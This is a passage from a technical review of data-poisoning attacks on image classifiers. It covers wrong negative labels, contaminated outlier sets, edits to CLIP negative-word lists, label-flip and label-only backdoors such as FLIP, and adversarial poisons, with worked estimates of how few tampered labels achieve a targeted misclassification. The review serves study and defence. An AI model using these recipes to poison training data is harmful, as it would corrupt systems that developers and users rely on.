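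| Dataset | Linear, ordinary loss | Linear, Libra | Network, ordinary loss | Network, Libra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 61.6% | 69.8% | 53.1% | 59.7% |
| MSRCv2 | 41.3% | 42.8% | 48.9% | 51.0% |
| BirdSong | 70.9% | 65.8% | 69.8% | 72.4% |
| Soccer Player | 53.2% | 55.3% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| Yahoo! News | 64.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 60.4% |

The gain on Lost is clear, and most of the other differences are small. With the linear model, Libra loss was about five points worse on two of the five datasets. These results measure only accuracy, so we can't tell whether the remaining errors became less confident.

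A text experiment in the same paper gives slightly more direct evidence about confidence. The network had to write a database rule for each input, and several rules were acceptable. In the version where the ordinary loss did worst, the network's top answer was acceptable for 32% of test inputs, and the average probability it gave to acceptable rules was also 32%. The most natural reading is that it gave acceptable rules nearly all its probability when it was right and almost none when it was wrong. Winner-takes-all training should produce this pattern, though when the network was wrong, it might have spread its probability over many bad rules instead of concentrating it on one. With Libra loss, both figures were 93%.

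### Negative labels as extreme label smoothing

A different line of work also connects negative labels with confidence. Label smoothing is a common way to keep networks from becoming too sure of themselves. It replaces the target "100% dog" with a blend of that target and equal probabilities for all K classes:

new target = (1 − r) × old target + r/K for every class

With three classes and a smoothing rate r of 0.3, the target becomes 80% dog, 10% cat and 10% deer. In *To Smooth or Not?*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022) also studied negative rates. At r = −0.3, the target is 120% dog, −10% cat and −10% deer. No network can output these numbers, but we can still compute the loss, which keeps falling as the network pushes cat and deer down, even after "dog" has almost all the probability.

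Wei and colleagues proved that learning from negative labels is equivalent to label smoothing as the smoothing rate r goes to minus infinity. With two classes, the smoothed loss is (1 − r/2) times the loss for the given label plus r/2 times the loss for the other one. Dividing by 1 − r/2 doesn't change which network is best, and it leaves the second loss with a weight of r/(2 − r). As r goes to minus infinity, this weight approaches −1, so the total approaches the loss for the given label minus the loss for the other.

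This difference is the negative of the gap between the two logits, so each unit increase in the gap lowers the loss by the same amount, however confident the classifier already is. With two classes, Libra loss is exactly this difference.

The theorem covers only two classes, where a negative label for one class is the same as a positive label for the other. It also concerns the difference of two losses, whereas the complementary loss flattens out as p approaches zero. With two classes, even the 2018 estimator of Ishida and colleagues reduces to the ordinary loss rather than this difference. The theorem makes overconfidence plausible for losses that never flatten, but we can't apply it to the complementary loss on ten classes.

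The paper's experimental results are mixed. On CIFAR-10 with 20% asymmetric noise, where a wrong label always names the next class in the list, a smoothing rate of −0.4 gave 19.7% accuracy when used from the start and 89.6% when used after 120 epochs of training with the ordinary loss. The researchers attribute the low accuracy to early overconfidence, which leaves training stuck in a poor solution. If the same happens with negative labels, wrong ones would do the most damage early in training, before the network has learned what cats look like.

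Wei and colleagues also report that on CIFAR-10 with 20% random errors, negative smoothing made networks very confident when right and unconfident when wrong. But they define confidence differently from this report, as the probability of the true class minus the average probability of the other classes. By that definition, a network can have low confidence while being almost certain of the wrong class. If a network shown a photograph of a cat gives "dog" 98% and "cat" 0%, it scores −0.11, the lowest possible value with ten classes. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the nine wrong classes gets the same score.

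### Measuring confidence on the errors

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

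The absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't show whether the classifier is too confident or not confident enough. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) illustrates this with a classifier trained on positive labels, some of which the researchers corrupted. The table gives the gap as average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Corrupted labels | Gap | ECE |
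|---|---|---|
| None | +6.6 | 7.0% |
| 10%, random | −4.6 | 6.4% |
| 20%, random | −12.3 | 13.1% |
| 40%, random | −24.3 | 24.4% |
| 20%, between easily confused classes | −7.2 | 8.9% |

With 10% random errors, the ECE barely changed, although the classifier went from overconfident to underconfident. Each noisy row comes from a single training run. The procedure also adjusted the final probabilities using labels with the same errors, so noise in training may explain only part of the drop in confidence. The direction of the change still agrees with the pooled arithmetic for random errors and with Wei and colleagues, who found that label noise lowered confidence in small two-dimensional examples.

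None of this settles what a targeted attack would do, and averages over a whole test set could easily miss one. Suppose 100 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are black cats, and a tampered network calls every one of them a dog with 95% confidence. These mistakes can add at most 0.95 percentage points to the ECE, which is small compared with the untampered classifier's 7.0% above. If the network is slightly underconfident on the other images in the bin containing these predictions, the mistakes could even lower its ECE.

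An experiment should therefore report how many images of the attacked class the network assigns to the target class, and with what average confidence. It should report the same figures for a network trained on untampered labels, since clean training can also produce overconfident mistakes. Because memorising and pooling differ, it should also separate the results for the tampered training images from those for new images.

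Measuring calibration requires trustworthy test labels. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows why on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with three human labels per image. The researchers grouped the classes into animals and vehicles and adjusted an existing model's probabilities to fit the human answers. Calibration seemed to improve when measured against those answers but worsened against the original CIFAR-10 labels. Correcting for the estimated error rates reversed both changes.

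*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a related correction for test labels that are wrong at a known rate. The correction calculates how often a prediction should agree with a noisy label and uses that to recover each confidence bin's true accuracy. It needs only the average error rate in each bin, but it assumes that a wrong label is equally likely to name any of the other classes. Someone who deliberately mislabels cats as dogs violates that assumption in the high-confidence bin, where the correction matters most here.

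Negative test labels are weaker still, because a prediction that avoids the ruled-out class may well be wrong, as *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) points out. If the attacker has also removed "not a dog" from the test labels on cat images, none of those labels contradicts a network that predicts "dog" with 99% confidence, and that confidence would seem, if anything, slightly too low.

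## What if the negative examples are images that belong to no class?

Developers also train classifiers on outliers, which are images that belong to none of the classes, like the teapot photograph mentioned earlier, so that the network learns to reject what it doesn't recognise. If someone slips cats in among the outliers, the network learns to reject cats, which usually produces low confidence rather than a confident wrong answer. Confident mistakes are more likely on the kinds of image that the outliers leave out. Researchers have measured the effect of randomly mixing images of the known classes into the outliers, and they have planted backdoors in classifiers that reject outliers. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that deliberately poisons the outlier set itself.

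### Confident answers to meaningless images

A standard classifier has no output for "none of these", because softmax divides 100% among the K classes whatever the image shows. An even split would signal doubt, but networks often don't produce one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports a test of an MNIST digit classifier on 10,000 images of random noise. Any digit given a probability above 50% counted as an error. The network made errors on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those errors. A CIFAR-10 network made errors on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images, with an average confidence of 84.4%.

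They attribute this to the networks behaving much like linear functions, whose outputs become more extreme as the input moves away from the training data. The gaps between logits grow, and softmax turns them into near-certainty. Almost half of the CIFAR-10 network's mistakes on noise were "frog", and none were "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck".

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for meaningless images that a network would assign to a chosen class. Their program repeatedly picked an image, altered it at random and kept the result if it beat the best score so far for any class. On MNIST, 200 rounds produced unrecognisable patterns that the network classified with a median confidence of 99.99%. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a version of the program that generated regular patterns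 reached a median of 88.1%, compared with the same network's median of 60.3% on real photographs.

### An extra class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by adding the fooling images to the training set as an extra class. They trained a new network on this set and ran the search again on that network. They could repeat this any number of times, adding each new batch of fooling images to the same class.

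The MNIST experiment started with 6,000 fooling images in an extra class, about as many as there are of each digit, and added 1,000 more in each round. By the fifteenth network, the extra class made up about a quarter of the training set. But the search still found fooling images, with a median confidence of 99.15% for the last network. The median had dropped to 72.5% and 76.1% in two of the earlier rounds, but it recovered each time.

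Retraining worked better on ImageNet. After one round, the classifier's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and its accuracy on real photographs stayed the same. This took 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number of images in an ordinary class. Without that imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the ImageNet network did better because computer-generated patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. A further test supports this. They gave the retrained network 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of pattern generator, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. The network had learned the generator's style, so the experiment is only weak evidence that it would reject meaningless images of another kind.

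The review *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) calls adding an extra class the simplest way to deal with outliers, but points out that someone has to collect examples of them and that they are usually too varied to model as a single class.

### Training for low confidence

A common alternative is outlier exposure, which Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, credit to Hendrycks and colleagues. It keeps the K classes and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over them when it is given an outlier:

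total loss = average ordinary loss on known images + λ × average outlier loss

outlier loss = −(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_K) / K

Here "known images" are images of the K classes, and λ sets the weight of the outlier loss. That loss is lowest when the classifier gives every class a probability of 1/K. The classifier rejects an image if its confidence in its prediction, or a similar score calculated from the logits, falls below a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the classifier accepts 95% of known images, then report the percentage of outliers it accepts.

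A training step of size 1 on an outlier changes each logit by 1/K − p, where p is that class's probability. Suppose the earlier cat photograph, with 65% for cat and 9% for dog, ends up among the outliers. One step lowers the cat logit by 0.55, raises dog by 0.01 and raises each of the other eight by 0.07. The wrong negative label "not a cat" would have raised dog by 0.17 and each of the others by 0.06. The negative label raises the runner-up most, while outlier exposure raises the least likely classes most, so this kind of mistake should make the network unsure rather than confident in "dog".

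### Cats among the outliers

Fukuda and Aizawa measured the effect of random contamination. They kept half of the CIFAR-10 training images as labelled data and mixed the other half into a pool of random photographs, in varying proportions. They then fine-tuned a trained network with outlier exposure and tested it on six sets of unfamiliar images. They repeated the experiment with CIFAR-100. The table gives the average percentage of outliers that the network wrongly accepted.

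| Share of the outlier pool showing known classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outlier training | 33.4% | 74.7% |
| 0% | 4.3% | 50.1% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 50.5% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 57.8% |
| 90% | 16.8% | 78.0% |
| 95% | 28.1% | 82.3% |

The method tolerates a lot of random contamination. Outlier training made the CIFAR-100 network worse only when 90% or more of the pool showed known classes.

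An attacker would not spread the contamination over all the classes, though. Take an idealised learner that treats all cats alike, and set λ to 1. If cats make up a share s of the labelled images and a share f of the outlier pool, the loss is lowest when

probability of cat = (s + f/K) / (s + f)

With half the pool drawn evenly from CIFAR-10, each class has s = 10% and f = 5%, so confidence on known images falls to 70%. Confidence on real outliers is 10%, and this wide gap may explain why the measured damage was small. If only 5% of the pool is contaminated, but all of it with cats, confidence on cats also falls to 70%, while the other nine classes are unaffected. In the experiment, twice that much random contamination barely changed the results.

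The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of known images, would make this worse for cats. If cats are a tenth of the known images and have the lowest scores, the threshold rejects about half of the cats and almost no other known images. An average over all classes would still look normal.

An attacker needs fewer images to target a smaller group. To lower confidence on all cats to 90%, cats would have to make up 1.25% of the pool, or 3,750 of 300,000 images. If a tenth of all cats are black, targeting only black cats would take 375 images, or 0.125% of the pool. That is still over ten times the share of a large web collection that attackers could have controlled through expired domains.

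The predicted answer remains "cat" however many cats the attacker adds, because the outlier loss never favours another class. An extra "none of these" class does allow the attacker to make the network confidently wrong, but only with many mislabelled cats. If every image counts equally, the attacker needs more than 5,000 cats in the extra class to outweigh the 5,000 labelled ones, and 45,000 to make the network reject cats with 90% confidence.

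Fukuda and Aizawa found that known images have a disproportionate effect on this training because the network is already sure of them. Its probabilities for the other classes are close to zero, so their −log p terms are very large. They replace −log p with a truncated Taylor series, which can't grow without limit and had between 30 and 300 terms in the main tests. With 95% contamination on CIFAR-10, the share of outliers accepted fell from 28.1% to 11.4%. Nobody seems to have tried this against contamination aimed at one class.

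### What the outliers leave out

A set of outliers can also mislead a classifier when all its images really are outliers, if it leaves out some kinds. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network until it made no errors on random noise, but they could still fool it by altering the noise slightly in the direction that raised the probability of a chosen class. Kong and Ramanan (2021) explain the general reason in *OpenGAN*. The outliers in a training set can't cover everything a system might encounter, so a detector trained on them tends to do poorly on other kinds.

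More recent work also finds that the choice of outliers matters a great deal. *RODEO* (2025) compared several kinds using AUROC, the probability that a random known image scores as more familiar than a random outlier (50% for guessing). Training with random noise as the outliers gave an AUROC of 64.4% on CIFAR-10 and 60.1% on MNIST, while outliers adapted to the known images gave 87.4% and 99.4%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that outlier exposure improved detection on most tests with unfamiliar classes but not on MNIST digits, probably because the digits look so unlike the natural images in the other tests. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) is one of several attempts to reduce the need for collected outliers by generating artificial ones, though producing a diverse enough set remains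 difficult.

These gaps are accidental, but someone who controls the outlier set could create one on purpose. If the known classes include "dog" and the attacker deletes every fox from the outliers, no training image directly lowers the network's confidence on foxes, and it may classify them as dogs with high confidence. This resembles the earlier attack with selected negative labels, since everything left in the training data is true. But deletion only removes protection, so at worst the network should handle foxes about as it would have without outlier training. Related animals left in the outlier set, such as wolves, may still protect against the mistake.

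Outlier exposure can lower accuracy even when nobody tampers with it. In the 2025 study, it lowered accuracy by more than 10%, compared with ordinary training, on images of the known classes whose appearance had changed. The network had apparently learned to assign low confidence to some images that it should have recognised.

### Rejecting images with a list of words

Some newer methods don't need any outlier images. They use CLIP, a vision-language model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. NegLabel, as Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *NegRefine*, describe it, works like this:

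1. It takes the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large database of English words, and uses CLIP to measure how similar each one is to the names of the known classes.
2. It keeps the 15% that are least similar. These are the negative words.
3. For each new image, CLIP measures the similarity to every class name and every negative word.
4. It calculates a score between 0 and 1 and rejects the image if the score is too low.

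The score is C / (C + N), where C is the sum of exp(100 × similarity) over the class names and N is the same sum over the negative words. Because of the exponential, a difference of 0.01 in similarity makes one word count 2.7 times as much as another.

That sensitivity causes errors when a negative word describes a known class. One ImageNet photograph of a daisy had a similarity of 0.319 to the class name "daisy" but 0.348 to the negative word "blue-eyed african daisy". The negative word therefore counted about 18 times as much, and with only these two terms, the score would be about 5%. Place names cause similar errors. A photograph of a beach matched "costa rica" better than "beach", although it wasn't taken in Costa Rica.

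NegRefine removes such words by asking a language model whether each negative word is a proper noun or a subcategory of any of the ten class names most similar to it. This deleted 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories, together about 24% of the list.

NegRefine also handles images that match both a known class and a negative word. For a photograph of a bee on a flower, "bee" had a similarity of 0.302 and the negative word "tickseed sunflower" had 0.319, so the older method rejected the image. The combined phrase "bee and tickseed sunflower" scored 0.344. NegRefine treats a large rise like this as evidence that the known class is in the picture, so it increases the image's score.

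The table gives the percentage of outliers accepted when ImageNet's 1,000 classes are the known ones. The first method, MCM, uses only the class names.

| Outlier test set | MCM | NegLabel | NegRefine |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 32.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 41.0% | 28.6% | 23.9% |
| Clean | 57.8% | 41.2% | 33.2% |
| NINCO | 79.3% | 68.7% | 62.0% |

Negative words help, but the best method still accepts most of the outliers in NINCO, the hardest test set. Ansari and colleagues chose these four sets because others contain too many images from known classes. When other researchers checked samples by hand, they found that 59.5% of the supposed outliers from the Places collection belonged to an ImageNet class. Known images can evidently get into an outlier collection even when no attacker puts them there.

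Nobody appears to have published an attack on the word list, but the daisy example suggests how one could work. An attacker who can edit the list could add a few words that describe daisies more precisely than "daisy" does, causing the system to reject photographs of daisies. This would have much the same effect as putting daisies among the outliers, but would need no images or retraining. Average results might not reveal the attack. Removing the 307 subcategories lowered the average share of accepted outliers by only 0.9 percentage points, although some of those words could make the system reject a known class. NegRefine's check for subcategories would probably catch this attack.

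Deleting words is less promising for an attacker. NegRefine became more accurate after a quarter of its list was removed, and Ansari and colleagues argue that a general word such as "island" makes up for a missing "tobago". To get foxes accepted as dogs, the attacker would probably have to delete most of the words that match a fox.

### Attacks that researchers have tested

The closest published experiment is the backdoor attack in *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024), which assumes the attacker controls 10% of an ordinary labelled training set. The attack adds one of two kinds of faint pattern to an image. An "in-trigger" makes the network accept an outlier as a known class, and an "out-trigger" makes it reject an image from a known class.

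To plant the in-trigger, they distorted known images until the images could stand in for outliers, added the pattern and kept the original class label. For the out-trigger, they added the pattern to a known image and put K copies of it in the training set, each with a different one of the K labels. The ordinary losses on those copies sum to exactly K times the outlier loss given above. The network therefore trains on the marked cat as if the image were in an outlier pool, even though the developer has no such pool.

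On CIFAR-10, the poisoned network had an AUROC of 90.3% on unmarked images and 7.3% on marked ones. A value that far below 50% means the network nearly always ranked the outliers as more familiar than the known images. Nine older backdoors, designed to make networks confuse the known classes with one another, lowered the AUROC only to between 47% and 68%. Seven backdoor defences left the new attack's AUROC between 6% and 16%.

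Poisoning may not explain the whole drop. Taghavi and Mirzaei made their triggers with the same methods that produce adversarial examples, which can fool a network trained on clean data. Their main tables don't include results for such a network tested with the same triggers, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the poisoned training data.

Other attacks give outliers the positive label of a known class, so that the network learns to accept them. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) defines one in which the outliers all come from a single undeclared class, as if someone labelled photographs of teapots "cat". *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) studies a similar attack on federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Dishonest participants label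 outliers as one known class, and poisoning 30% of their data was often enough for their local models to learn the association. However, the basic attack was detectable because these models differed so much from those of honest participants.

The damage from such labels can extend beyond the planted images. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) tested poisoned networks on outliers unrelated to the attack. Many of the networks tended to put these outliers in the poisoned class too, so a network trained on teapots labelled "cat" might also call kettles cats. Clean networks also favoured some classes for unfamiliar images, as the 2014 network did with frogs. Anyone testing for this kind of poisoning would therefore need to compare the suspect network with clean ones.

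## How do these attacks compare with flipped labels, altered images and backdoors?

An attacker who flips a positive label can name the wrong class directly, whereas a wrong negative label only counts against the right one. But by the earlier arithmetic, with ten classes, changing the network's answer for a whole class takes about nine times as many flipped positive labels as rewritten negative ones. Other attacks alter images or add unlabelled ones without changing the label file. Several of these also make the network learn one class's features under another class's label.

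Researchers have measured all of these attacks on classifiers trained with positive labels or captions, so we can only infer how they would work with negative labels. The experiments date from 2012 to 2023, and their success rates apply to the networks of that period. Newer attacks can be just as simple. In the 2025 attack on federated learning, dishonest participants gave outliers the positive label of a known class.

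### Choosing which labels to flip

To find the most damaging labels to flip, an attacker has to predict how the classifier will respond to them, and that depends on the outcome of training. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, wrote this as one optimisation problem inside another:

- Outer problem: within a fixed budget, choose the flips that maximise the classifier's loss on correctly labelled test data.
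- Inner problem: find the classifier with the lowest training loss on the tampered labels.

Trying every combination is hopeless. There are more than 7 × 10^30 ways to flip 20 labels out of 300, and the researchers gave up on an exhaustive search after a month. Their shortcut looks for tampered labels that the original classifier would get badly wrong but a retrained classifier would fit well:

minimise (retrained classifier's loss on the tampered labels) − (original classifier's loss on the tampered labels)

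The program alternates between two easier steps. It trains the classifier with the flips held fixed, then chooses new flips with the classifier held fixed. This takes about three seconds for 300 training examples.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on support vector machines, which separate two classes by placing a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. They compared it with simpler ways of choosing which labels to flip. The table shows what share of 200 training labels each method had to flip before the classifier did no better than random guessing. Each range covers ten data sets.

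| Labels flipped | Straight boundary | Curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest the boundary first | 52–83% | 37–84% |
| At random | 37–47% | 7–42% |
| Furthest from the boundary first | 17–46% | 4–32% |
| Chosen by the optimisation | 17–44% | 2–22% |

Flipping the labels of examples near the boundary, the hard cases that a careless annotator might get wrong, did the least damage. With a curved boundary, the optimised attack had to flip less than 10% of the labels on five of the ten data sets. However, the training sets were tiny, and on nine of the ten data sets the attacker had to flip a larger share of the labels as the training set grew from 100 to 300 examples.

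With only two classes, changing "cat" to "dog" is the same as labelling a cat "not a cat", so these results apply equally to wrong negative labels. The earlier arithmetic assumed an idealised learner that treats all cats alike. Such a learner would still classify cats correctly until half the labels were wrong, and the attacker would gain nothing by picking particular cats. In these results, however, the choice of examples made a large difference, so the estimate of 56 rewritten labels per 1,000 cats may be too high for an attacker who can work out which cats matter most.

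Image networks with many classes may be harder to steer. In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao tried to make a network assign every image to one chosen class. Putting that class's label on ordinary images of other classes didn't achieve this, and it barely lowered overall accuracy. They therefore altered each image before mislabeling it, raising the logit of its true class and lowering the logit of the chosen one. They reasoned that an image with no trace of the chosen class would force the network to expand that class the most. Their negative result with unaltered images doesn't rule out a narrower attack that only makes the network classify cats as dogs.

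### How few labels change one prediction?

An attacker may target a single photograph. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) measured how much each CIFAR-10 prediction depends on particular training images. They trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the training set, and recorded the margin for every test image. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class, so a negative margin means a wrong answer.

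For each test image, they then fitted a simple formula:

predicted margin = constant + sum of the weights of the training images present

The formula has one weight for each of the 50,000 training images, and the fitting method pushes most weights towards zero. A large positive weight marks a training image that supports the correct answer, usually a similar-looking one from the same class. Although training a network is far from linear, the formula predicted the average margins on new random halves almost perfectly.

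An attacker can use the weights to choose which images to tamper with. The researchers estimate that for about half of the test images, removing at most 200 to 250 training images, chosen separately for each test image, would make the network misclassify that image. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 would be enough. They checked the estimates for 300 test images by retraining without the chosen images, and the prediction changed in over 90% of cases.

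Mislabelling training images is much more efficient than removing them. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 training images (0.07% of the training set) was enough to flip the prediction. Removing a cat image only takes away support for "cat", while labelling it "dog" also adds support for "dog". Wrong negative labels have a similar advantage over selected true ones, since replacing "not a dog" with "not a cat" narrowed the gap twice as fast as replacing it with another true label.

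A set of 35 is small, but each test image needs its own, so changing many answers takes many sets. The attacker also needs the training images and a great deal of computing time.

With negative labels, an attacker might need to change even fewer. If 35 flipped labels can outweigh the correct ones, the prediction effectively depends on about 70 influential images. Under the uniform assumption, only about eight of those would be labelled "not a dog", and changing four or five of them to "not a cat" would reverse the balance. This rough inference probably makes the attack look too easy, because a network can't learn much from eight labels of each kind. One trained on negative labels has to combine information from many more than 70 images before it can recognise a cat.

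### Backdoors from labels alone

Most backdoor attacks alter images. The attacker adds a mark, called a trigger, to some training pictures and gives them the target class's label, so that the network learns to associate the two. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* describes a method called FLIP that achieves this without putting the trigger into any image the victim trains on. It has three steps:

1. The attacker privately trains a network with an ordinary backdoor, using images that do contain the trigger, and saves its weights at many points along the way.
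2. Starting from one of these saved points, the attacker compares two training steps. One uses the images with the trigger. The other uses the clean versions with adjustable labels, which can spread probability over several classes. The attacker changes those labels to bring the two steps closer together, and repeats this from many saved points.
3. The attacker ranks the images by how strongly the adjusted labels favour a wrong class over the right one, then flips the labels at the top of the list.

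The second step minimises the squared distance between the two resulting sets of weights, divided by the squared length of the original step. If the distance were always zero, the victim's network would end up identical to the backdoored one. In practice the match is approximate, but often close enough for the attack to work.

The table shows how often a 32-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 assigned trucks with the trigger to the target class.

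| Labels flipped, out of 50,000 | Wave pattern over the whole image | Small patches in the four corners | Three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

With the wave pattern and 1,000 flipped labels, accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.4% to 90.7%. The attack depends heavily on the trigger, and it largely failed when the trigger was three altered pixels. It also depends on the network. With the same wave pattern and number of flips, the success rate was 81.2% on an 18-layer ResNet and 48.0% on VGG-19, an older design. On Tiny ImageNet, the success rate levelled off at about 57%.

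The attack's success depends mostly on which images are relabeled. Flipping random labels, or those of the images that most resemble the trigger pixel by pixel, took roughly ten times as many flips. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the victim will train. Labels designed for the 32-layer network still gave 98% success on the 18-layer one with 1,500 flips. Knowing the training images matters more. The attack weakens gradually as the attacker knows fewer of them, so a crowd worker who sees only a small share of the dataset would be at a disadvantage.

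The same paper tests labels supplied by another network, a practice called knowledge distillation. A teacher network with an ordinary backdoor responded to the trigger 99.9% of the time, but a student trained on its labels did so only 0.2% of the time. The student's training images did not contain the trigger, so the teacher had labelled them normally. To pass the backdoor on, the attacker had to design the labels for those clean images. Similarly, an ordinary backdoor in a vision-language model that makes negative labels would probably do little harm unless the trigger appears in the images it labels.

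### Would this work with negative labels?

The experiments with FLIP used positive labels, so we have to infer from the learning rules how well it would work with negative ones. FLIP needs labels that produce a particular training step. At the start of training, when all ten classes have a probability of 10%, the positive label "deer" raises the deer logit by 0.9 and lowers each of the others by 0.1. The negative label "not a truck" lowers the truck logit by 0.1 and raises each of the others, including deer, by only 0.011.

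If nine negative labels on nine similar images rule out every class except deer, their combined step raises the deer logit by 0.1 and lowers each of the others by 0.011. This step has the same direction as the step from a positive deer label, but is a ninth of the size. Honest negative labels are weaker than honest positive ones by the same factor, so using negative labels doesn't weaken the attacker's signal relative to the honest one.

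Of the nine correct negative labels for deer, eight are also true of trucks, and only "not a truck" would be false. If FLIP selected 1,000 trucks to relabel as deer, about 111 of them would already carry "not a deer" under uniform negative labels. Changing those 111 labels to "not a truck" would give the whole group the same label counts as deer. The attacker would change 0.22% of the labels in the dataset instead of the 2% needed to relabel all 1,000, and a reviewer would find no false labels on the other 889 images.

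A version of FLIP for negative labels seems possible, but it would probably be less reliable than the original. The network would have to learn what the 1,000 trucks have in common from only 111 unusual labels, while the other 4,000 trucks still have normal ones. With positive labels, all 1,000 images carry the signal. Also, true labels such as "not a ship" barely change the network once it is nearly certain that a picture shows a truck. FLIP does work well, though, when it imitates only the first pass through the data, before the network is so certain.

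### Altered images with correct labels

An attacker can also alter the images and leave every label correct. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) used a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images to turn every training image into an adversarial example. They adjusted the pixels in 250 small steps to increase the network's loss on the correct label, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then trained a new ResNet on the altered images with their original labels.

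The new network's accuracy on ordinary test images was 6.25%, compared with 94.56% after clean training. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy only to 90.52%, so the damage came from the particular changes made to the images. The network had fitted the altered images almost perfectly, yet it recognised only 6.16% of the originals.

The alterations add features that people hardly notice but that networks associate with a different class. If the attacker alters dogs towards "cat" and keeps the label "dog", the network learns that cat features mean "dog" and then calls ordinary cats dogs. Fowl and colleagues observed this pattern when they altered each class towards one fixed other class. When they relabelled each altered image with the class that the original network assigned to it, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, even though a person would consider the new labels wrong. In effect,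 the attack mislabels the features that the network uses, although the label still matches what a person sees.

To lower accuracy across all classes, the attacker must alter nearly all the training images. When 10% of the images were left clean, the network reached 85.34% accuracy, slightly better than the 82.30% it reached when trained on the clean images alone. The altered images were almost useless for training, but they no longer did harm. An attacker who wants to damage only certain classes needs to alter only those. In a face recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect, and accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%.

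The same alterations should also mislead a network trained on negative labels. Suppose the attacker adds cat features to all the dog images before honest annotators label them. The annotators still see dogs, so they label one in nine "not a cat" and none "not a dog". Every label is true, but the network learns to associate cat features with the label counts of a dog. To get the same result by changing only the labels, the attacker would have to rewrite all 111 "not a dog" labels per 1,000 cats. However, the real cat images would still have their own labels, and the attacker would have to alter those images too to prevent them from correcting the mistake.

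### Labels that a network guesses

In semi-supervised learning, most images have no label, and the network trains partly on its own guesses. Many methods use a guess only when the network's confidence passes a high threshold, such as 95%, which leaves a lot of images unused. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Pseudo-Negative Labels for Image Classification* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) uses the uncertain images too, by turning each guess into a negative label.

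Two networks train side by side. One predicts a class for a mildly altered copy of an image, say "dog", and the program picks another class at random, say "truck". The other network trains on a strongly distorted copy of the same image with the label "not a truck", using the complementary loss. The networks also swap roles, and each also trains on negative labels made from its own guesses.

A wrong guess often still gives a correct negative label. If the image shows a cat and the network guesses "dog", the label is wrong only when the random class happens to be "cat". With m negative labels drawn per image,

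error rate of the negative labels = m/(K − 1) × error rate of the guesses

If 18% of the guesses are wrong on a ten-class problem, only 2% of the negative labels are wrong. This reduction offers little protection when the network repeatedly makes the same mistake. Suppose it guesses "dog" for a share f of the cats and "cat" for the rest. The cats are then labeled "not a cat" at a rate of f/9 and "not a dog" at a rate of (1 − f)/9. The network learns to favor "dog" over "cat" when f passes one half, as it would if it trained on the guesses themselves.

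The protection also weakens during training because the method keeps drawing new negative labels. If the network keeps guessing "dog" for a particular cat, that image has a 91% chance of receiving "not a cat" at least once in 20 draws. Over enough draws, the image receives every negative label except "not a dog", and together these labels amount to the positive label "dog".

Xu and colleagues also offer a version that is more likely to rule out classes the other network tends to confuse with the guessed class. This makes correct labels more informative. But if the networks often confuse cats with dogs, a cat that one of them mistakes for a dog has more than a one-in-nine chance of getting the label "not a cat", so the formula above would understate the error rate.

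An attacker could exploit this by making the network's guessed labels wrong. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* describes such an attack on methods that train on guessed positive labels. To make the network classify a particular cat photograph as a dog, the attacker takes a dog image from the labelled data and blends it with the cat in many small steps, from almost entirely dog to almost entirely cat. The attacker then adds all the blends and the cat photograph itself to the unlabelled images.

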